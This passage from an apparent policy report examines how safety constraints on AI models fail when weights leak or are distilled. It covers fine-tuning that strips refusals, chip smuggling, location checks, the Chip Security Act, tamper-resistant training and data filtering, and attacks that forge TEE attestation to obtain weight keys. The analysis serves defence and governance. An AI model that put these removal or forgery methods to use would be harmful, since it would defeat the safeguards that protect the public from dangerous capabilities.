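Suppose an employee leaves the bank with a copy of the licensed model. If the copy is encrypted and the employee doesn't have the data key, the model can't run, and every constraint holds for as long as that key stays secret. But if the key leaks three years later, the employee can open the file. Changing the second key on the key server doesn't prevent this, because the old data key still opens the stolen file.

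If the employee has readable weights, the model will run on any machine with enough memory. The copy keeps its trained refusals but loses the filter, the attestation check, the monitor and any rule in the bank's chips. At first it will decline the plain question about nerve agents that the original declines, but it will answer any rephrased version that only the filter would have caught. Further training can then remove the refusals. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the cost of reusing or fine-tuning stolen weights at near zero.

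A thief may keep a stolen model private, but an open-weight release deliberately gives everyone the same file, and nobody can count the copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users increasingly make fine-tuned versions and adapters. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

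A copier can also imitate a model by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. This doesn't require copying any files, and the second model has new weights and a new hash.

| What the copier has | Does it run? | Trained refusals | Filters and hardware rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file without the key | No | Locked in the file | Still effective |
| Readable weights | Yes | Included, but removable | Left behind |
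| Open-weight release | Yes | Included, but removable | Only if the user adds them |
| Distilled imitation | Yes | Only what the imitator trains in | Left behind |

### Distillation

A distilled model is trained outside the protected boundary, on answers the original model gave through its normal interface. Someone can collect those answers even when the TEE, the key broker and the encrypted links all work perfectly.

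The data is small compared with the weights. At about four bytes of English text per token, five billion tokens take up 20 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of the 400-gigabyte model in NVIDIA's tests. If a limit on outgoing data made it take a year to steal that model's weights, 20 gigabytes of answers could still get out in 18 days.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data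 from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models after mid-2025. At least some of the dates or names must be wrong, although this doesn't refute the general accusation.

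China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Most of the statement defends the practice and doesn't address what each company did. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

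The two governments mostly argue about property and competition, but what the imitation learns matters more for a safety constraint. An imitator chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Even Keel News (2026) reports that a White House memo in April accused foreign actors of deliberately stripping security protocols from distilled models. Presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memo, also argued that such models' abilities may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection might slow the next imitation, but a model already trained keeps whatever it learned.

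The three agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators. These measures are all for people who run a service. The last would give worse answers to customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. The measures are also harder to apply when a TEE hides the prompts from the developer, because the detector then has to run inside the TEE, as the filter does.

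None of the measures works for a model that is already public. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. Moonshot could run it privately and collect as many answers as it liked.

### Where a readable copy can run

A readable copy of a model needs a computer with enough memory, and most computers have no mechanism to stop it from running. Even GPUs with a protected mode usually run with it off. Jain and colleagues write that most models run without confidential computing today because it slows them by 10% to 20%. NVIDIA's own tests on Blackwell show much smaller slowdowns. Whatever the slowdown, an owner who has readable weights can leave the protection off without losing anything.

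Smugglers get around the export controls meant to keep the best American chips out of some countries, above all China. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice in 2025, that had used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs in about eight months. If each GPU cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 GPUs, enough to run about 140 separate copies of the model with three trillion weights, at 38 H100s per copy.

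A scheme that only NVIDIA and AMD adopt would not cover other companies' chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports an allegation that Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A rule built into American chips would not have affected them.

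Smaller models can also run on ordinary gaming GPUs, and running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip that can barely run a useful model when new may run a much better one a few years later.

### How fast governed chips could take over

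Building rules into new chips would eventually change this. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that these would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last that long. A government currently needs to persuade or compel only the few companies that make nearly all advanced chips, but production is becoming less concentrated.

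A simple model shows what the spreading would achieve. Assume that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that every new chip is governed from some date onwards, and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* years, the ungoverned share of the total is

1 / 2.5^*t*

This share falls quickly, to 40% after one year and about 2.6% after four. It falls much less if some new chips escape the scheme, for instance because another country makes them. The last column assumes that 10% of new capacity does:

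| Years | Total capacity | Ungoverned share, all new chips governed | Ungoverned share, 10% escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% | 24% |
| 4 | 39 | 2.6% | 12% |

With a 10% leak, the ungoverned share of computing can never fall below 10%, and the amount grows nearly fivefold in the four years. Even with no leak, the amount does not shrink, but stays constant, and the share falls only because the rest of the world's capacity grows.

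Ungoverned capacity would also keep growing while the first governed chip is developed. At the same rate of growth, it would reach about four times today's level after 18 months of development and 39 times after four years. Retirement would reduce these amounts, since data centres replace chips that use too much electricity, but someone with one stolen model to run may still use the old chips despite the electricity bill.

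Whether 2.6% is small depends on the rule being enforced. If the ungoverned chips amounted to ten million GPUs, an invented figure, and inspectors found and registered 99.9% of them, 10,000 would remain. That is too few for a training run that needs 100,000 GPUs, so a limit on training would hold. But those 10,000 could run 263 copies of the model with three trillion weights. Chip coverage is therefore a sensible way to enforce limits on large training runs, but it would do little to stop one copied model from running.

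### Checking where a chip is

Regulators would have a better chance of finding smuggled chips if the chips could prove where they were. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals measure delay instead. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so

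maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

which comes to 150 kilometres for each millisecond.

If a GPU exported to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark server in the city within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the chip may be abroad or the network may be busy.

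The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or the owner could leave a different computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access might extract this key. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, and their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Nobody has shown that it works across hundreds of thousands of chips, or against an owner who tries to imitate another GPU's fingerprint.

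In an early study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged delay measurement the most promising way to verify a chip's location. It estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the same estimates and describes a demonstration on H100s. Redesigning a chip typically takes two or three years, but James Petrie argues that NVIDIA's chips already contain the necessary key. If so, a firmware update could be enough, and IAPS thinks the change could take as little as six months.

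The most careful assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable each was. They prefer delay measurement combined with physical inspections over GPS-like methods, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. They expect the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial".

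CSET treats the results as leads for investigators, who would then visit the site. The system would also make smuggling more expensive. But CSET finds significant shortcomings that limit the system's net value, and thinks they have received too little attention in the debate. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that one body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without this record, a regulator could learn that a chip was in Dubai and still not know whether that was a violation.

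Location verification doesn't prevent someone from running a stolen model in a country where the hardware is allowed. If the bank's former employee runs the stolen weights on a legally purchased GPU in Ohio, the check can correctly confirm that the GPU is in Ohio, where it is allowed to be.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been debating a bill based on this idea since May 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. A delay measurement could count as the mechanism, but so could a company's attestation or a site inspection. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text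 allows "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits.

The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press published a similar criticism that the proposal doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

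On 12 November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that NVIDIA had been more positive in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told the magazine that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster also said that NVIDIA "never put anything in writing", so this is one side's account of the conversation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account agrees with CSET's finding that the system is feasible. NVIDIA also sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, but the company would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

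The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defence bill text that negotiators released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills that restrict exports. The remaining steps are the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

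Much of the public argument has been about off-switches, which the bill does not require. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area.) The clause answers NVIDIA's complaint about kill switches, but it also means that a smuggled chip can fail its location check and keep running any model its owner has. The law would help investigators find the chip but would not enforce a constraint on the model.

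Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip can connect.

### A wall around governed devices

The designers of flexHEG, the sealed device with a guarantee processor, accept that some chips will stay outside their scheme. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose keeping powerful models off those chips. Governed devices would send weights only to other governed devices, creating what they call "a kind of logical wall". A model trained inside the wall could be run and fine-tuned there, under whatever rules the devices enforce, but could never leave.

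A developer could still train a new model on ordinary chips, so the scheme also needs checks that don't depend on its own devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing AI chips, drawn from manufacturers' sales records, followed by random inspections of the data centres that hold them. Owners might send some of these chips back for a retrofit. Inspectors would also visit chip factories, and intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Most advanced chips belong to a few large companies, so Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find nearly all of them, though not those in every secret government facility.

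Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming GPUs, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips. Training a frontier model on thousands of home computers will probably never be practical, and a company that bought gaming GPUs in bulk would attract attention. A malicious person could still use a few of them to run or fine-tune a model. Aarne and Petrie reply that this person probably wouldn't have the weights of a powerful model, because the scheme would protect them.

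That reply is reasonable if the wall holds, but it puts almost all the weight on secrecy. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that extracting a powerful model "may only require compromising one device". Their own checks are much better at catching cheating on a large scale. In one, inspectors take apart a random thousandth of all new devices to look for sabotage. If *n* devices in a batch have a hidden flaw, the chance that the inspectors examine at least one of them is

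1 − 0.999^*n*

The inspectors' chance of finding at least one flawed device is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and over 99.99% if there are 10,000. They would probably catch a secret training project but miss a single device altered to extract a finished model.

Copies of a model can also end up outside the hardware's control without anyone breaking a device. The developer can publish the weights, unless the rules forbid it, and an outsider can train an imitation on the model's answers.

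A governed device could be less useful to smuggle than an ordinary one, depending on how its owners had configured it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish devices that only verify from devices that enforce. A device that only verifies will run anything its owner wants, and the owner can stop sending reports once the device is out of reach. A device that enforces would still block forbidden work in a secret data centre. It could also stop working when it was too far from a trusted landmark, a kind of rule that the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require.

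Better algorithms will let people outside the scheme do more with the same chips every year. Aarne and Petrie argue that the same advances help the largest developers, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, a treaty needs to govern only the most capable models at any given time and can let older abilities spread. That makes sense for threats where the outcome depends on who has the strongest model, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. It is less reassuring for the nerve-agent rule, because a model that can give usable instructions remains dangerous when better models exist, unless defences against nerve agents have also improved.

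### The case against restricting weights

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting access to weights may make matters worse. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. By one count Gomes cites, 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, while the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. For countries that can't train their own, an open-weight model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. If governments remove that option without replacing it, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they are doing.

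The evidence for this displacement is suggestive. Gomes points to chip smuggling, to the release of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 despite export controls, and to a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that they outnumber those who give up. The Gartner survey also concerned public chatbots at work, so it is weak evidence about downloaded weights.

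Gomes instead proposes governing the chips and letting weights circulate. Three rules would come first: governed hardware would keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would be tied to particular attested machines, and chips would lose some of their abilities unless they checked in periodically. Gomes admits that old chips would stay outside the system for years but compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The treaty worked even though it let countries keep using old equipment for years while production of the chemicals fell.

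The comparison fails for the rules this arrangement most needs to enforce. Damage to the ozone layer adds up tonne by tonne, so cutting emissions by 97% removes most of the harm. But if 97% of computing capacity is governed and the weights are public, someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use the other 3%. Gomes's second rule has a related problem. Governed chips can block an unregistered copy of a model, but once the weights are public, someone can run it on a chip without that rule.

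Gomes is right, though, that keeping one model's weights secret doesn't control which model people use. If the bank's licensed model is slow or expensive, or its filter constantly blocks requests, an employee can download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop without a filter. The hardware would still protect the licensed model, and its attestation reports would still be valid, but the employee would be using the other model.

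## Fine-tuned models

The bank may have good reason to train its licensed model further on its own letters and forms, for example so that the answers use the right product names. Pogorelec reports that businesses already fine-tune open models on their own data. A thief could fine-tune a stolen copy to remove its refusals. The two kinds of training are technically almost the same, and what hardware can do about them depends on whether the training happens inside the protected boundary.

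### Outside the boundary

Anyone who can read a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, and researchers have known since 2023 that this is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts early results, including one in which a team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing.

Newer models have been no more resistant to fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

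*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) is the broadest measurement, covering nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full, specific and convincing answer. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer. Under one attack, Llama 3 scored 0.83 with 8 billion weights and 0.93 with 70 billion.

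Removing refusals also matters more as models learn more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's usable danger as

accuracy on dangerous topics × share of dangerous requests answered

As an invented example, suppose a small model gets 40% of the facts right and a large one 80%, and each answers 5% of dangerous requests before tampering and 95% afterwards. Multiplying the two rates gives a score that rises from 0.02 to 0.38 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.76 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two model families, with models of up to 405 billion weights, and found that the gap between the scores before and after tampering widened with model size in both.

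Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to train one, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a study of terrorist misuse, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in such versions.

A developer who plans to publish weights needs to know what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose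 developer has reported a test of this kind before release.

### Damage by accident

A bank that fine-tunes a model on its letters and forms might unintentionally remove some of the model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

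The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. Cao and colleagues made 15 versions of it with small add-on files. Six answered at most 1.4% of the requests, and the other nine answered between 34% and 59%.

The type of training data only roughly predicted the result. School mathematics problems barely weakened refusals in most models, but in one they increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 23 to 35 percentage points. Chance also affected some results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. In 4 of the 40 combinations that used add-on files, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't.

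The damaged models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple detector of harmful requests to each original model's internal state at the end of the user's request, and it worked equally well on all 138 new versions. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved furthest in the versions that refused least.

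Someone who checked only whether a model still recognised harmful requests would therefore approve all 138 versions. The later reading might work as an early warning that takes little compute. For each of the eight models, it was lower in every version with weakened refusals than in any version without them. The gap could be tiny, though (0.45 against 0.46 in one model), so the reading couldn't replace asking the model harmful questions and checking its answers.

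### Fine-tuning inside the boundary

A key broker or guarantee processor can reject any weights whose hash is not on its list. This would stop an administrator who had fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, but it would also stop a bank that had fine-tuned the model to write letters. A write-once store like the one in the secure weight module is stricter, because nobody can load new weights into it. Both approaches suit customers who never need to change the model.

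For other customers, the developer could allow fine-tuning only through an attested service:

1. The bank encrypts its letters and sends them to a TEE that holds the licensed model.
2. An approved program trains the model there, and the readable weights never leave protected memory.
3. A second program tests how the new version responds to harmful requests.
4. If the new version passes, the service signs its hash and the key broker adds that hash to its list.

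Gekker and colleagues write that fine-tuning a model needs protection equivalent to that for running it, but they list confidential fine-tuning among the projects that still need work.

The protection in this scheme depends mostly on the third step. A hash identifies the new weights exactly, but nobody can tell from it how they behave. A draft specification that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force defines how to sign a hash of a model's weights and leaves the verification of behaviour out of scope. Each legitimate fine-tune produces a new hash, so someone has to find out what the model does before deciding whether to approve it.

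Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should not accept a fine-tuned version just because it was made from the approved model, by the approved program, on checked data, although this would be a simpler way to approve versions. In their experiment, the same model, program and data sometimes produced both a version that kept its refusals and one that lost many of them. All the data was harmless, so checking the data does not show that the resulting model is safe.

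Fine-tuning can also compromise the safety training of a model whose weights are secret. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

Whoever approves a fine-tuned model has to decide what counts as failing a safety test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two automatic judges on the same fine-tuned models. One checked whether an answer was harmful, and the other whether the model had complied with the request. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because a model can comply and still give a safe answer. The same model version could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

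The number of versions matters too. If customers submit 1,000 fine-tuned models and 61% have weakened refusals, as in Cao and colleagues' experiment, a test that catches 95% of the weakened models will still approve about 30. The share with weakened refusals could be lower or higher with real customers' data.

The law mostly leaves retesting a fine-tuned model to the developer. Gomes points out that, under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little compute to count as significant. A bank's duty to retest a model it has fine-tuned would have to come from its contract, or from a key broker that won't release the key without a test result.

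An attested service, unlike a list of hashes, lets the developer control how the training happens. Hossain and colleagues note that some defences work only if one party controls the fine-tuning, so such defences suit companies that offer fine-tuning as an online service. Attestation could extend that control to a server in the bank's own building. For example, *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve the internal structure that refusals depend on. The developer could require such a method and then test the result.

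### Small add-on files

Adapters need separate treatment, because a check on the original weights misses them. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. One common kind of adapter stores two thin tables for it, which the inference engine multiplies together and adds to the original:

weights in use = W + B × A

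If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Their product still has a correction for every number in W.

A small adapter file can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmful fine-tuning scored an average of 0.81 with adapters and 0.82 when all the weights were changed. A rule that allowed only small changes would let through an attack about as effective as full retraining.

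The remedy is to measure the adapter along with the model:

measurement = H(H(original weights) ‖ H(adapter))

Tools for signing collections of files already exist. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describes an open format for signing a model of any size spread over several files. But an inference engine may load a new adapter hours after the attestation check, so the approved software has to check each adapter before using it.

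Approving each file separately is not enough. The mathematics problems that had little effect on most models weakened refusals in one, so a test result for an adapter applies only to the model it was tested with. Some software can also combine adapters, and nobody may have tested the combination. Ten approved adapters can form 1,023 combinations. The simplest rule is to list the approved combinations of model and adapters and reject all others.

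### Making a constraint hard to train away

These checks don't apply to weights that have left the boundary in readable form. Some researchers have instead tried to build models that keep their safety constraints after further training, wherever it happens.

An early example was TAR, published in 2024, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights to withstand them. Independent tests have been disappointing. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the published TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without the defence. But it scored only 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original, partly because it did not answer in the requested format. They also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, and none withstood a full-strength attack.

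Some defences did better against weaker attacks. Booster, for example, reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model when the attack was short and only 2% of its data was harmful. That might help a customer who weakens refusals by accident, but a determined thief would use a stronger attack.

Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, each a small update to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the figure at several hundred when other teams test them. Even thousands of steps would be a low barrier, since *Open Technical Problems* estimates that running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

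**Filtering the training data.** A model can't reveal information it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the first and largest body of training text. A more selective version used a small AI classifier to decide which of those documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models' other abilities were not noticeably worse.

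The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. They also did not regain the missing knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly undid those other defences. This was a much stronger result than any for trained refusals. But each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do.

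The filtered models could still use an answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a text containing it. Adding another defence reduced this, but no combination withstood an attack that both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model. Filtering also suits only constraints that depend on rare knowledge. A model needs no special facts to write a convincing fraudulent email, so a developer couldn't filter out that ability without removing a lot of ordinary writing from the training data.

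Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

### The newest tests of filtering

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 suggest different conclusions. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models again. In an ordinary attack, the filtered model learned to answer 58.5% of the biology questions in its training set, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When they prepared the attack differently, the filtered model reached 69.3%. On questions it had not seen, it scored 54% against 60%, a difference too small to trust with only three runs of each. They could also make the unfiltered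 model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

They argue that how quickly a model relearns something depends on more than how much of it the model has forgotten. As proof, they construct a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the right answers and still learns them in one step. Missing information alone therefore can't guarantee that a model will be slow to retrain, though a particular filtered model may still be. Their attack ran for only 293 steps and was tested on one family of models.

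Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering. While training a model on the filtered data, they regularly interrupted to push its weights away from predicting the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

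| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But an attacker still needs little text to undo the suppression. By this measure, it would take about 0.01% as much as the largest model's original training, which used about 20 billion tokens.

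These numbers also seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well it predicted medical text. The models, topics and filters also differed. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies how resistance was tested.

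### What remains when the hardware fails

Suppose the bank's former employee has obtained readable weights. The protections they still face depend on what the developer did before delivering the model:

| Protection | What it still does for a readable copy |
|---|---|
| Approved hashes, write-once store or attested training | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | Stop people who don't fine-tune the model or find an uncensored version |
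| Tamper-resistant training | Adds a little work, sometimes at a large cost in ability |
| Filtered training data | Leaves out some dangerous knowledge, until someone teaches it or supplies it in the prompt |

Only filtering the training data makes stolen weights less useful, and it can't be done after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. If a model can already explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer has to rely on keeping the weights secret.

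Filtering and hardware could also work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model use it only for trusted users. The company can't encrypt a single topic within a model's weights, but it could encrypt this database and release the key only to approved machines. The database would then stay encrypted even if the model's weights leaked.

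## When the root of trust itself is broken

Encrypted weights are only as safe as the check that releases their key. The key broker's only information about the bank's server comes from a signed report, and a valid signature proves only that the signer had the signing key. Someone who has extracted that key from a chip can fill in a report with the approved measurements, the current challenge and their own transport key, and sign it. The broker can't distinguish this report from a genuine one because everything it can check is correct.

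A leaked attestation key can break every link in the chain of trust at once. An ordinary PC with no TEE can pass as an approved server, so the broker releases the weights' key to it. The forger can also sign the hash of any answer together with the measurement of a respected public filter, so such a signature is no longer evidence that the filter ran.

### What the 2025 attacks showed

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. All three require physical access and target the memory chips outside the CPU.

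| Attack | Server memory | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | The attestation key of Intel's SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Access to read and change SGX's protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (current) | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and a signing key from inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The costs come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, KU Leuven (the Belgian university behind Battering RAM), and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had put the cost of a setup for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built theirs from second-hand parts with a hobbyist's tools.

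TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the servers companies are buying now. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's owner already has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that uses TEEs, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Stricter approval rules would not have helped. The broken Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", the best Intel's checks can give. The researchers used its key to sign a report full of nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification still accepted it at the highest level of trust. The WireTap team also used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in TEEs, and the network sent them its master secret. A key broker given a forged report would hand over the key to a model's weights in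 the same way.

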